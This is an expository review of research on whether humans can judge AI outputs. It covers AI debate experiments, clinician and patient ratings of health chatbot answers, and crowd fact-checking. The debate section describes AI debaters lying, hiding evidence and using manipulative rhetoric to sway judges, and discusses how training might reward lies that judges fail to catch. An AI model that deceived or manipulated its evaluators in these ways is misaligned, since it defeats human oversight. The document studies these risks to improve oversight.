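The models in this experiment are far weaker than those of 2026, which make fewer mistakes on such tasks. In Arena's accuracy data, popularity and accuracy still diverge among current models, but the data don't measure how often a particular error fools a voter. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same wrong answers from a current model to people with different skills, time limits and sources. It would also be useful to give some of them an opponent to the model, such as a second AI system rewarded for pointing out invented quotations.

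## AI debates decided by non-expert judges

OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either of them. Both systems answer the same question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The systems train by playing against each other, and only winning earns a reward.

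In the dispute over diet and pancreatic cancer, one AI system might defend the low-fat diet while the other explains why that advice is wrong for these patients, perhaps quoting a hospice's guide. A lay judge who would have approved the low-fat answer on its own might now reject it, with no medical knowledge beyond what the two systems presented.

### Why a lie should lose

The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". When one system makes a false statement, the other can win by exposing it. Training discourages lying if the judge understands the objection and rules against the liar, but rewards lying if the judge sides with the liar anyway. Training therefore favors honesty only if honest systems win more than half of their debates against liars. This must hold on every subject, not just on average, because a system could otherwise learn to lie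 only on subjects where most judges share a false belief.

A debate can be short because it follows one line of disagreement. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both systems play well, each has already raised its best objection, so the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute and does not need a full list of each place's merits.

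A mathematical example shows how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. Suppose one system gives 78,498 as the number of primes below a million. It must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The first system then divides it again, and after about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test whether one number is prime. More generally, a judge limited to quick calculations can check one system's solutions to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP and probably much more.

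Human judges are less dependable than this idealised judge. They tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, so a system that opens with a popular falsehood may win whatever its opponent says. They may also lose track of a long debate. Some questions require weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, while a debate narrows to a single piece. The evidence must also be impossible to fake, since two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if neither can show the coin. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one way to reduce bias, but this helps only if most of the judges don't share the bias.

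### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first tests with people used reading comprehension, because researchers could create an expert and a non-expert by showing a story to only one of them. All of these experiments used questions from QuALITY, the dataset also used for the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Judges chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The experiments are now dated, since the debaters were people or models much weaker than those of 2026.

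In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited 194 crowdworkers, who earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer. They had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, so they could search it but not read it all. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had short extracts that human writers had picked to support each answer, and in a third they had the extracts plus a written argument for each answer. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Neither argument responded to the other, so nobody challenged false claims.

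Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added rebuttals. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group, who had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could look at the story, which may have left the arguments with little to add.

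In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw none of the story except short quotations that debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. All worked at New York University, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a judge questioned a single advocate who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

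A single advocate can hide evidence more easily than a debater can. Advocates for wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of all single-advocate sessions that judges got wrong, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest advocate. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence 46% of the time, and 25% of the time the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other.

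Judges also stated how confident they were, and earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. Someone who stops immediately and says "50%" scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates but −1.24 for consultancies. After questioning a single human advocate, judges therefore scored worse on average than if they had admitted at the outset that they didn't know.

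When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right more often in debates between skilled people than in GPT-4's debates, and less often in consultancies, but these differences were not statistically significant.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used a stronger debater, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The judges were 21 paid annotators who had passed a trial phase. They could not see the story, but software verified the debaters' quotations from it. With only the question and the two answers, judges were right 60% of the time. A single AI advocate raised this to 78%, and a debate raised it to 88%, about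 as high as people score when they can read the story. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were, but measured the effect with AI judges rather than people. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. When a single advocate argued instead, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate, which resembles the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues found with people. The 2018 proposal depends on the debate result, which still lacks a direct test with human judges.

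### Judges with firm beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, and could cite reference sources that the judges did not have at the start. Each session lasted about 11 minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

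| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for judges with mainstream beliefs, but for sceptics the advantage could be due to chance.

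The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so a judge's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of their accuracy on these particular claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether debate can overturn a firm false belief. Judges who started out confident and wrong provide a better test. Debate corrected 33% of them and a single adviser corrected 42%, although this difference too could be due to chance. Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs. Among confident judges who started out right, 13% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after hearing a single adviser.

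Debate's advantage also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. In this experiment it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Calculated from the figures that Rahman and colleagues give, judges were right about 84% of the time after an adviser defended the truth and 37% of the time after it defended a falsehood. If the adviser is right in a share r of cases, the judges' accuracy is

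0.84r + 0.37(1 − r).

This equals the 70% that judges achieved with debate when r is about 0.70. A single adviser that was right more often than that would have served people better than a debate, if they reacted to it in the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in a similar position to a judge with a single adviser. Debate is therefore most useful when chatbots often get the question wrong or when a system may be trying to mislead.

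### Larger studies in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 507 people recruited through Prolific. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The judges lacked expertise in these topics, but the researchers hid no source text from them. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. The judges chose between two specific statements before and after reading the debate, in which each side took three turns of up to 100 words.

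The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single advocate, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below 50%, so a debate that left them guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. With about 100 people in each condition, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

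Carro and colleagues also tested small groups of judges. Members of the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after talking it over for three to ten minutes, so discussion changed little, as in court juries. When the researchers instead combined individual verdicts by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, barely above the average of about 61% for individual judges. Giving more weight to confident judges' votes raised this to 65.3%, perhaps because confident judges were more accurate. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

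*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater's style can influence the verdict. Each of 369 Prolific participants judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI system accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both were told to use only facts from the story. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions. For comparison, other participants judged a plain debate about the same story.

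The manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The study had too few judges to determine which styles worked. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so unselected rhetoric might have less effect. But training AI systems to win debates would also select for persuasive rhetoric. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the manipulative style, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

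Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap may come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order, because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order the same within each one. Across both orders, judges were right only about half the time. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although better judges may have been more likely to cite it.

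Recent evidence on single advocates is also discouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than people but gained less of an advantage from arguing for the truth. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

### Experiments with AI judges

Human verdicts are slow to collect (Khan and colleagues' human study took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time), so researchers often use AI judges instead. In that study, GPT-4 Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time with debate, 54% with a single advocate and 48% with neither. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters trained against each other. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and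 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged COVID-19 debates more accurately than people did (78.5% against 70.1%). They also used AI judges for claims about climate change.

Carro and colleagues' results were more mixed. Judging without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus made their verdicts worse. Debate's success with one AI judge is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another, and even weaker evidence that it will work with people. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such supervision methods in production.

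### What the procedure can and cannot replace

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who had not read the stories were right 60% to 88% of the time, depending on what they heard. The procedure made up for nearly all of their missing knowledge. Their skill at judging still mattered, as it did in Michael and colleagues' study, where the better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of debates between people.

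Much of the benefit seems to come from evidence the judge can trust. Extracts helped Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, but arguments did not. Judges did best in the two experiments with verified quotations, and far worse in the two studies from 2026, which had none. Those studies differed in other ways too, but Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotations directly with AI judges. These judges were most accurate when they saw quotations alone, and removing quotations from the arguments made them less accurate. Competition between debaters may therefore help mainly by bringing out the relevant evidence, and their arguments may partly obscure it.

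If the judge cannot verify anything, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a coherent story that the judge has no way to reject. Genuine evidence can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that framing can affect how people interpret truthful evidence, even when they can check each claim. A quotation about the benefits of low-fat diets may be accurate but describe healthy adults, and a lay judge then depends on the other debater to point this out.

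Long, technical evidence is also a problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, which the debaters narrow to one inference between concepts the judge has never encountered. The judge may be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but might also miss a hidden flaw. The stories in these experiments were only a few thousand words long. A medical question could depend on dozens of trials of uneven quality, and no single quotation would show how to weigh them.

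Researchers cannot measure whether debate works on questions of value. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and an AI judge, and its design left no way to score the judge's accuracy. Debaters can correct a factual mistake behind a moral view, such as a false belief about how often chatbots give harmful advice. But if two people accept the same facts and still disagree about whether a chatbot should advise cancer patients on diet, the verdict shows only which side persuaded the judge.

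## Health answers rated by clinicians and the public

A patient with pancreatic cancer can tell whether a chatbot's dietary advice is clear and kind, but usually not whether it is right. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Settings*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 76 studies in which people rated AI health answers. Clinicians usually did all the rating in studies of clinical care, while public health studies more often included other raters alongside them. The most common criteria were accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, but researchers had no standard way of measuring them.

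Leaving the rating to clinicians makes sense if patients miss bad advice and clinicians agree on what counts as bad. Patients do seem to miss much of it, but whether clinicians agree depends heavily on what they are judging.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people notice when a medical answer is inaccurate. The researchers took 150 questions patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians said whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and the rest, mostly rated "maybe" or worse, as low-accuracy.

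In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written the answers. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants said whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
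| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, eight percentage points less than the high-accuracy ones. Their trust in the low-accuracy answers, and their willingness to follow them, were about the same as for the doctors' answers. In a separate test, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, and were as confident when wrong as when right.

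Presentation probably helped the AI. Participants found its answers easier to understand than the doctors' forum replies, some of which were hasty and full of typing errors. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training has no reason to think GPT-3's answer is worse, and might even see its caution as responsible.

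The 87% is not quite a false positive rate, because an answer with three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" counted as low-accuracy although no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference. Since these were different people, prejudice against AI may not explain the whole gap, but it could have pushed some acceptable answers into the low-accuracy group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay people barely distinguish answers physicians endorse from those they doubt, but weaker evidence that lay people would accept plainly dangerous advice.

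Physicians' approval can diverge from accuracy too. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers to real clinical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited. A doctor's satisfaction rating may reflect preference, as a patient's does.

### What patients notice

A medically correct answer can still leave most of a patient's questions unanswered. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers from an AI and from physicians to questions about weight-loss surgery. They rated the AI's answers only slightly clearer than the physicians' (4.8 against 4.6) but much more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2). They found the physicians' answers too short and the AI's a little too long. A surgeon who checked the same answers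 only for errors would miss most of these differences.

Patients sometimes rate AI health conversations less favourably than clinicians do. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic talked to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. On the criteria both groups used, clinical evaluators tended to rate the conversations more favourably than the patients did. The patients were mostly positive, but they were more often neutral about whether the chatbot was honest and would keep their information confidential. Unlike an evaluator reading a transcript, a patient takes a risk by trusting the chatbot, because they have to decide what to tell it.

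The two groups may also compare the chatbot with different alternatives. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of type 2 diabetes using interviews and ratings, suggested that patients compare AI with having no information, while physicians compare it with adequate care. Patients valued the chatbot's constant availability most. Physicians welcomed it as a source of education but refused to let it adjust insulin. The patients and physicians did not rate the same texts, however, so some of the contrast may come from what each group saw.

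In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had users and clinicians rate the same conversations. They built a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by collecting background, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions. They randomly assigned users of a health app to this chatbot or to a control version of the same model with minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 people. Users completed a survey after 460 conversations. Three primary care clinicians divided 272 conversations among themselves and rated them without knowing which version they were reading.

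No survey answer correlated significantly with any of the clinicians' ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction is no substitute for clinical review, and that clinical quality does not guarantee that patients feel helped. But the test was a demanding one. A correlation had to be reliably stronger than 0.30 to count, and only one clinician rated each conversation. Unreliable ratings weaken a correlation according to the formula

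observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other).

If the clinicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.3 and the patients' 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as only about 0.27. The clinicians also rated over 90% of conversations as safe, which left little variation for patients' opinions to match.

The two groups did agree about which chatbot was better. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of conversations with the special chatbot and 51% with the control, and patients felt prepared after 74% and 57%, respectively. As with translations, ratings that are a poor guide to a single output can still help compare systems. This was only one comparison, though, and patients might not have noticed if the better-organised chatbot had also been less safe.

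### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

If clinicians are to provide the ground truth, it should not matter much which clinician a developer asks. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. They designed the messages around dangers such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or punishing behaviour related to ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

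Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes. They then separately scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the reliability of their scores, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC).

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
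|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
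| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, the conventional limit for "poor" reliability. The ICC for all factors together was 0.27. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a developer would have to average the ratings of nine such psychiatrists to reach 0.75 for all factors together, which the same convention calls excellent, and the ratings of 32 to reach it for boundaries alone.

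Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, their scores differed from their shared mean by 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was marginally higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602 against 0.598 for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The stronger evidence is that the six answers that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

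The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest scores overall, put safety first and generally passed an answer if it could not hurt anyone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C, the strictest overall, stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know.

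The raters differed most over boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

### Principle, error or missing information

Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement is principled rather than a measurement error. On their account, further training would not remove it, and an average would represent nobody's view. They present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for replication with other panels.

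The dispute over boundaries supports them. A and C could each state a defensible standard, and C's scores match the standard C described. Explaining the form to them again would not settle whether a chatbot should carry a disclaimer.

Some of the statistics show less than they seem to. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist systematically scoring low where another scored high. But a constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. If one rater gives every answer a 2 and another gives every answer a 4, alpha is close to −1, even though neither is responding to the answers. They also point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. Since C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, we would expect about 157 such cases even if C's scores were unrelated to A's. C applied a firm standard, so C's scores contain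 almost no information about which answers were better.

The wording of the scale may have added to the psychiatrists' disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults. An answer that had no disclaimer but did not overstep did not fit any level well, so the psychiatrists had to use their own judgment. Better wording could fix that part of the disagreement.

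Jafari and colleagues say psychiatrist C saw the most potential for harm, and treat this as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. On their printed scales, however, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would make C the psychiatrist who found the answers safest. Either the researchers misread the scores, which weakens the evidence for C's outlook, or C used the scale backwards, which means some of the disagreement is measurement error.

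Most harm scores were also near the safe end, and a lack of variation lowers the ICC. The low figures for these factors therefore do not mean that psychiatrists usually gave widely different scores to the same answer.

The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it cannot separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of scoring high or low. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can often explain their choices more coherently than they made them. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study did not measure how consistent each one was. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, have them state their outlook before rating, and have them rate some answers again weeks later. If the disagreement is principled, psychiatrists who share an outlook should agree with one another more than with the rest, and their later scores should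 match their earlier ones.

A third explanation is that the psychiatrists lacked information. Each saw only one message and one answer, with no history or reply from the user. B had to imagine the person receiving the answer, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with the same principles could therefore give different scores without either making a mistake. The study shows that these experts' labels were unreliable and that a difference of principle was behind at least the largest gap, but it does not show how much such differences contributed to the other gaps.

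### HealthBench and physician-written criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots released in 2025, uses checklists instead of general scales. Physicians wrote criteria for what an answer should contain or avoid, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score depends on the points earned out of those available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, typically applying 12 to each summary. About 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share.

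OpenAI checked the grading by having physicians apply the shared criteria themselves, usually two to each case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They cite OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as the model agreed with physicians. By their own count, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

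Even the higher agreement figure, 77.5%, is modest after correcting for chance. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.36. These figures cover only the 34 shared criteria, so they do not measure how well physicians agree on the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of the checklist.

Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, whereas Jafari and colleagues found large gaps between their psychiatrists. A yes-or-no question about one feature may leave less room for a rater's general strictness to affect the grade than a five-point scale does. Most of the variation, 82%, was specific to particular cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it.

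Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. They split on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. They also split on only 13% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because they can agree that a good reply admits the uncertainty. The higher rate for missing context fits B's remark about imagining different patients, but missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining variation may arise because each physician's own judgments are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

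### Dietitians and psychologists compared with AI judges

Similar difficulties arise when experts choose between two answers. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for each field, on subjects such as managing a disease through diet, food allergies, depression and suicide. The experts and AI judges saw the same two answers to each request, picked the better one overall, and answered narrower questions, such as which was more accurate, clearer or better suited to the individual.

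On overall preference, the AI judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the kappas would be about 0.36 and 0.28 if each answer won about half the time. Szymanski and colleagues take this as a reason to keep experts involved. An AI judge could well approve the low-fat diet for the pancreatic cancer patient, just as a lay rater might. But 64% is poor only if two psychologists would agree with each other much more often, which the disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists makes doubtful. The AI judges were also models from 2024.

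### What narrower criteria settle

Clinicians can agree well on sensitive material if the rating form is detailed enough. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a rubric for how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their answers determined the ratings on five dimensions. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, far higher than any the three psychiatrists achieved.

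Training seems to have been part of the reason. In an earlier trial, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians with little training on the rubric gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The rubric also changed between the two studies, which may explain some of the improvement. The six clinicians in the later study all worked for Spring Health, the company that created the rubric, and received feedback between batches, so another company's clinicians might agree less.

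These results are evidence that experts can sometimes agree about suicide and chatbots. They do not show that the clinicians had resolved the dispute between psychiatrists A and C, because the rubric resolved it for them by classing a failure to mention being an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician with C's views can apply that rule accurately while thinking it too lenient. The developers state in *VERA-MH* (2026) that the rubric measures safety and not whether a chatbot's support is effective, so a chatbot could satisfy it without helping anyone recover.

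Detailed items can also magnify small disagreements, because the worst fault on each dimension determines the rating. When two of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians disagreed, the most common split, at 27.5%, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item, such as whether the chatbot had provided a suitable crisis line, could move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

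Having physicians rate single sentences instead of whole answers can raise agreement on some qualities and lower it on others. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Agreement on correctness, measured by Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.30. A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer and on what the patient needs. Agreement about whether an answer disclosed risks was low with both methods, perhaps because raters have to notice what is missing. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess would use every label equally often, so it overstates agreement when raters call nearly everything correct.

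The extra detail raised the time per answer from about four minutes to almost eight. At the physicians' rate of $25 an hour, each rating cost $3.19 instead of $1.66. Checking three sentences instead of six gave similar results for about half the cost.

Judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when a clinician and an AI judge both called a medical answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. Rating answers on separate criteria would reveal such differences, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how to weight them.

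Suppose a checklist for the pancreatic cancer question awards 8 points for rejecting the low-fat diet, 4 for referring the patient to a dietitian and 3 for acknowledging how distressing weight loss can be. An answer that meets only the first criterion beats one that meets only the other two, by 8 points to 7. If the referral is worth 6 points instead, the second answer wins by 9 to 8. Even if the raters agreed on which criteria each answer met, the winner would still depend on the weights. A dietitian's training is the best guide to whether the low-fat diet is wrong, but it may not settle how much sympathy should count, and patients can reasonably claim a say in that.

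## AI-written fact-checks rated by volunteers on X

Researchers who test medical chatbots usually ask clinicians to judge the answers, but X (formerly Twitter) relies on volunteers to judge fact-checks, even medical ones. Its Community Notes programme adds short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. AI systems now write many of the notes, but only human volunteers can rate them, and the ratings determine which notes the public sees. This assumes that lay people can recognise a good fact-check. Before any AI system wrote a note, researchers had tested lay people on a similar task, judging whether news is accurate.

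### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best-known evidence in favour of crowds comes from Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook gave them 207 articles that its software had flagged as possibly needing a fact-check. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The lay raters, 1,128 American crowdworkers, rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's name. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small, politically balanced groups of lay raters.

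The three fact-checkers did not agree very closely with one another. The average correlation between two of them was 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When lay raters knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation rose to 0.66, which is significantly higher. Lay ratings are also cheap, at about $0.90 per story according to MIT News.

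The comparison flatters the crowd, however. Its score is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker's score is a correlation with one other. An average contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to predict. If the three fact-checkers' ratings vary equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average means a typical correlation with any one of them of

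0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.57,

which is below 0.62. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, make the same point using figures from the study's appendix. On equal terms, the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker. That is still a good result for people who had read only a few lines.

Crowds did best on articles where the professional fact-checkers agreed with one another. A group of 26 lay raters who knew the publisher had an 86% chance of rating an article that most fact-checkers called true above one that they did not. The figure was about 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and about 75% for the rest.

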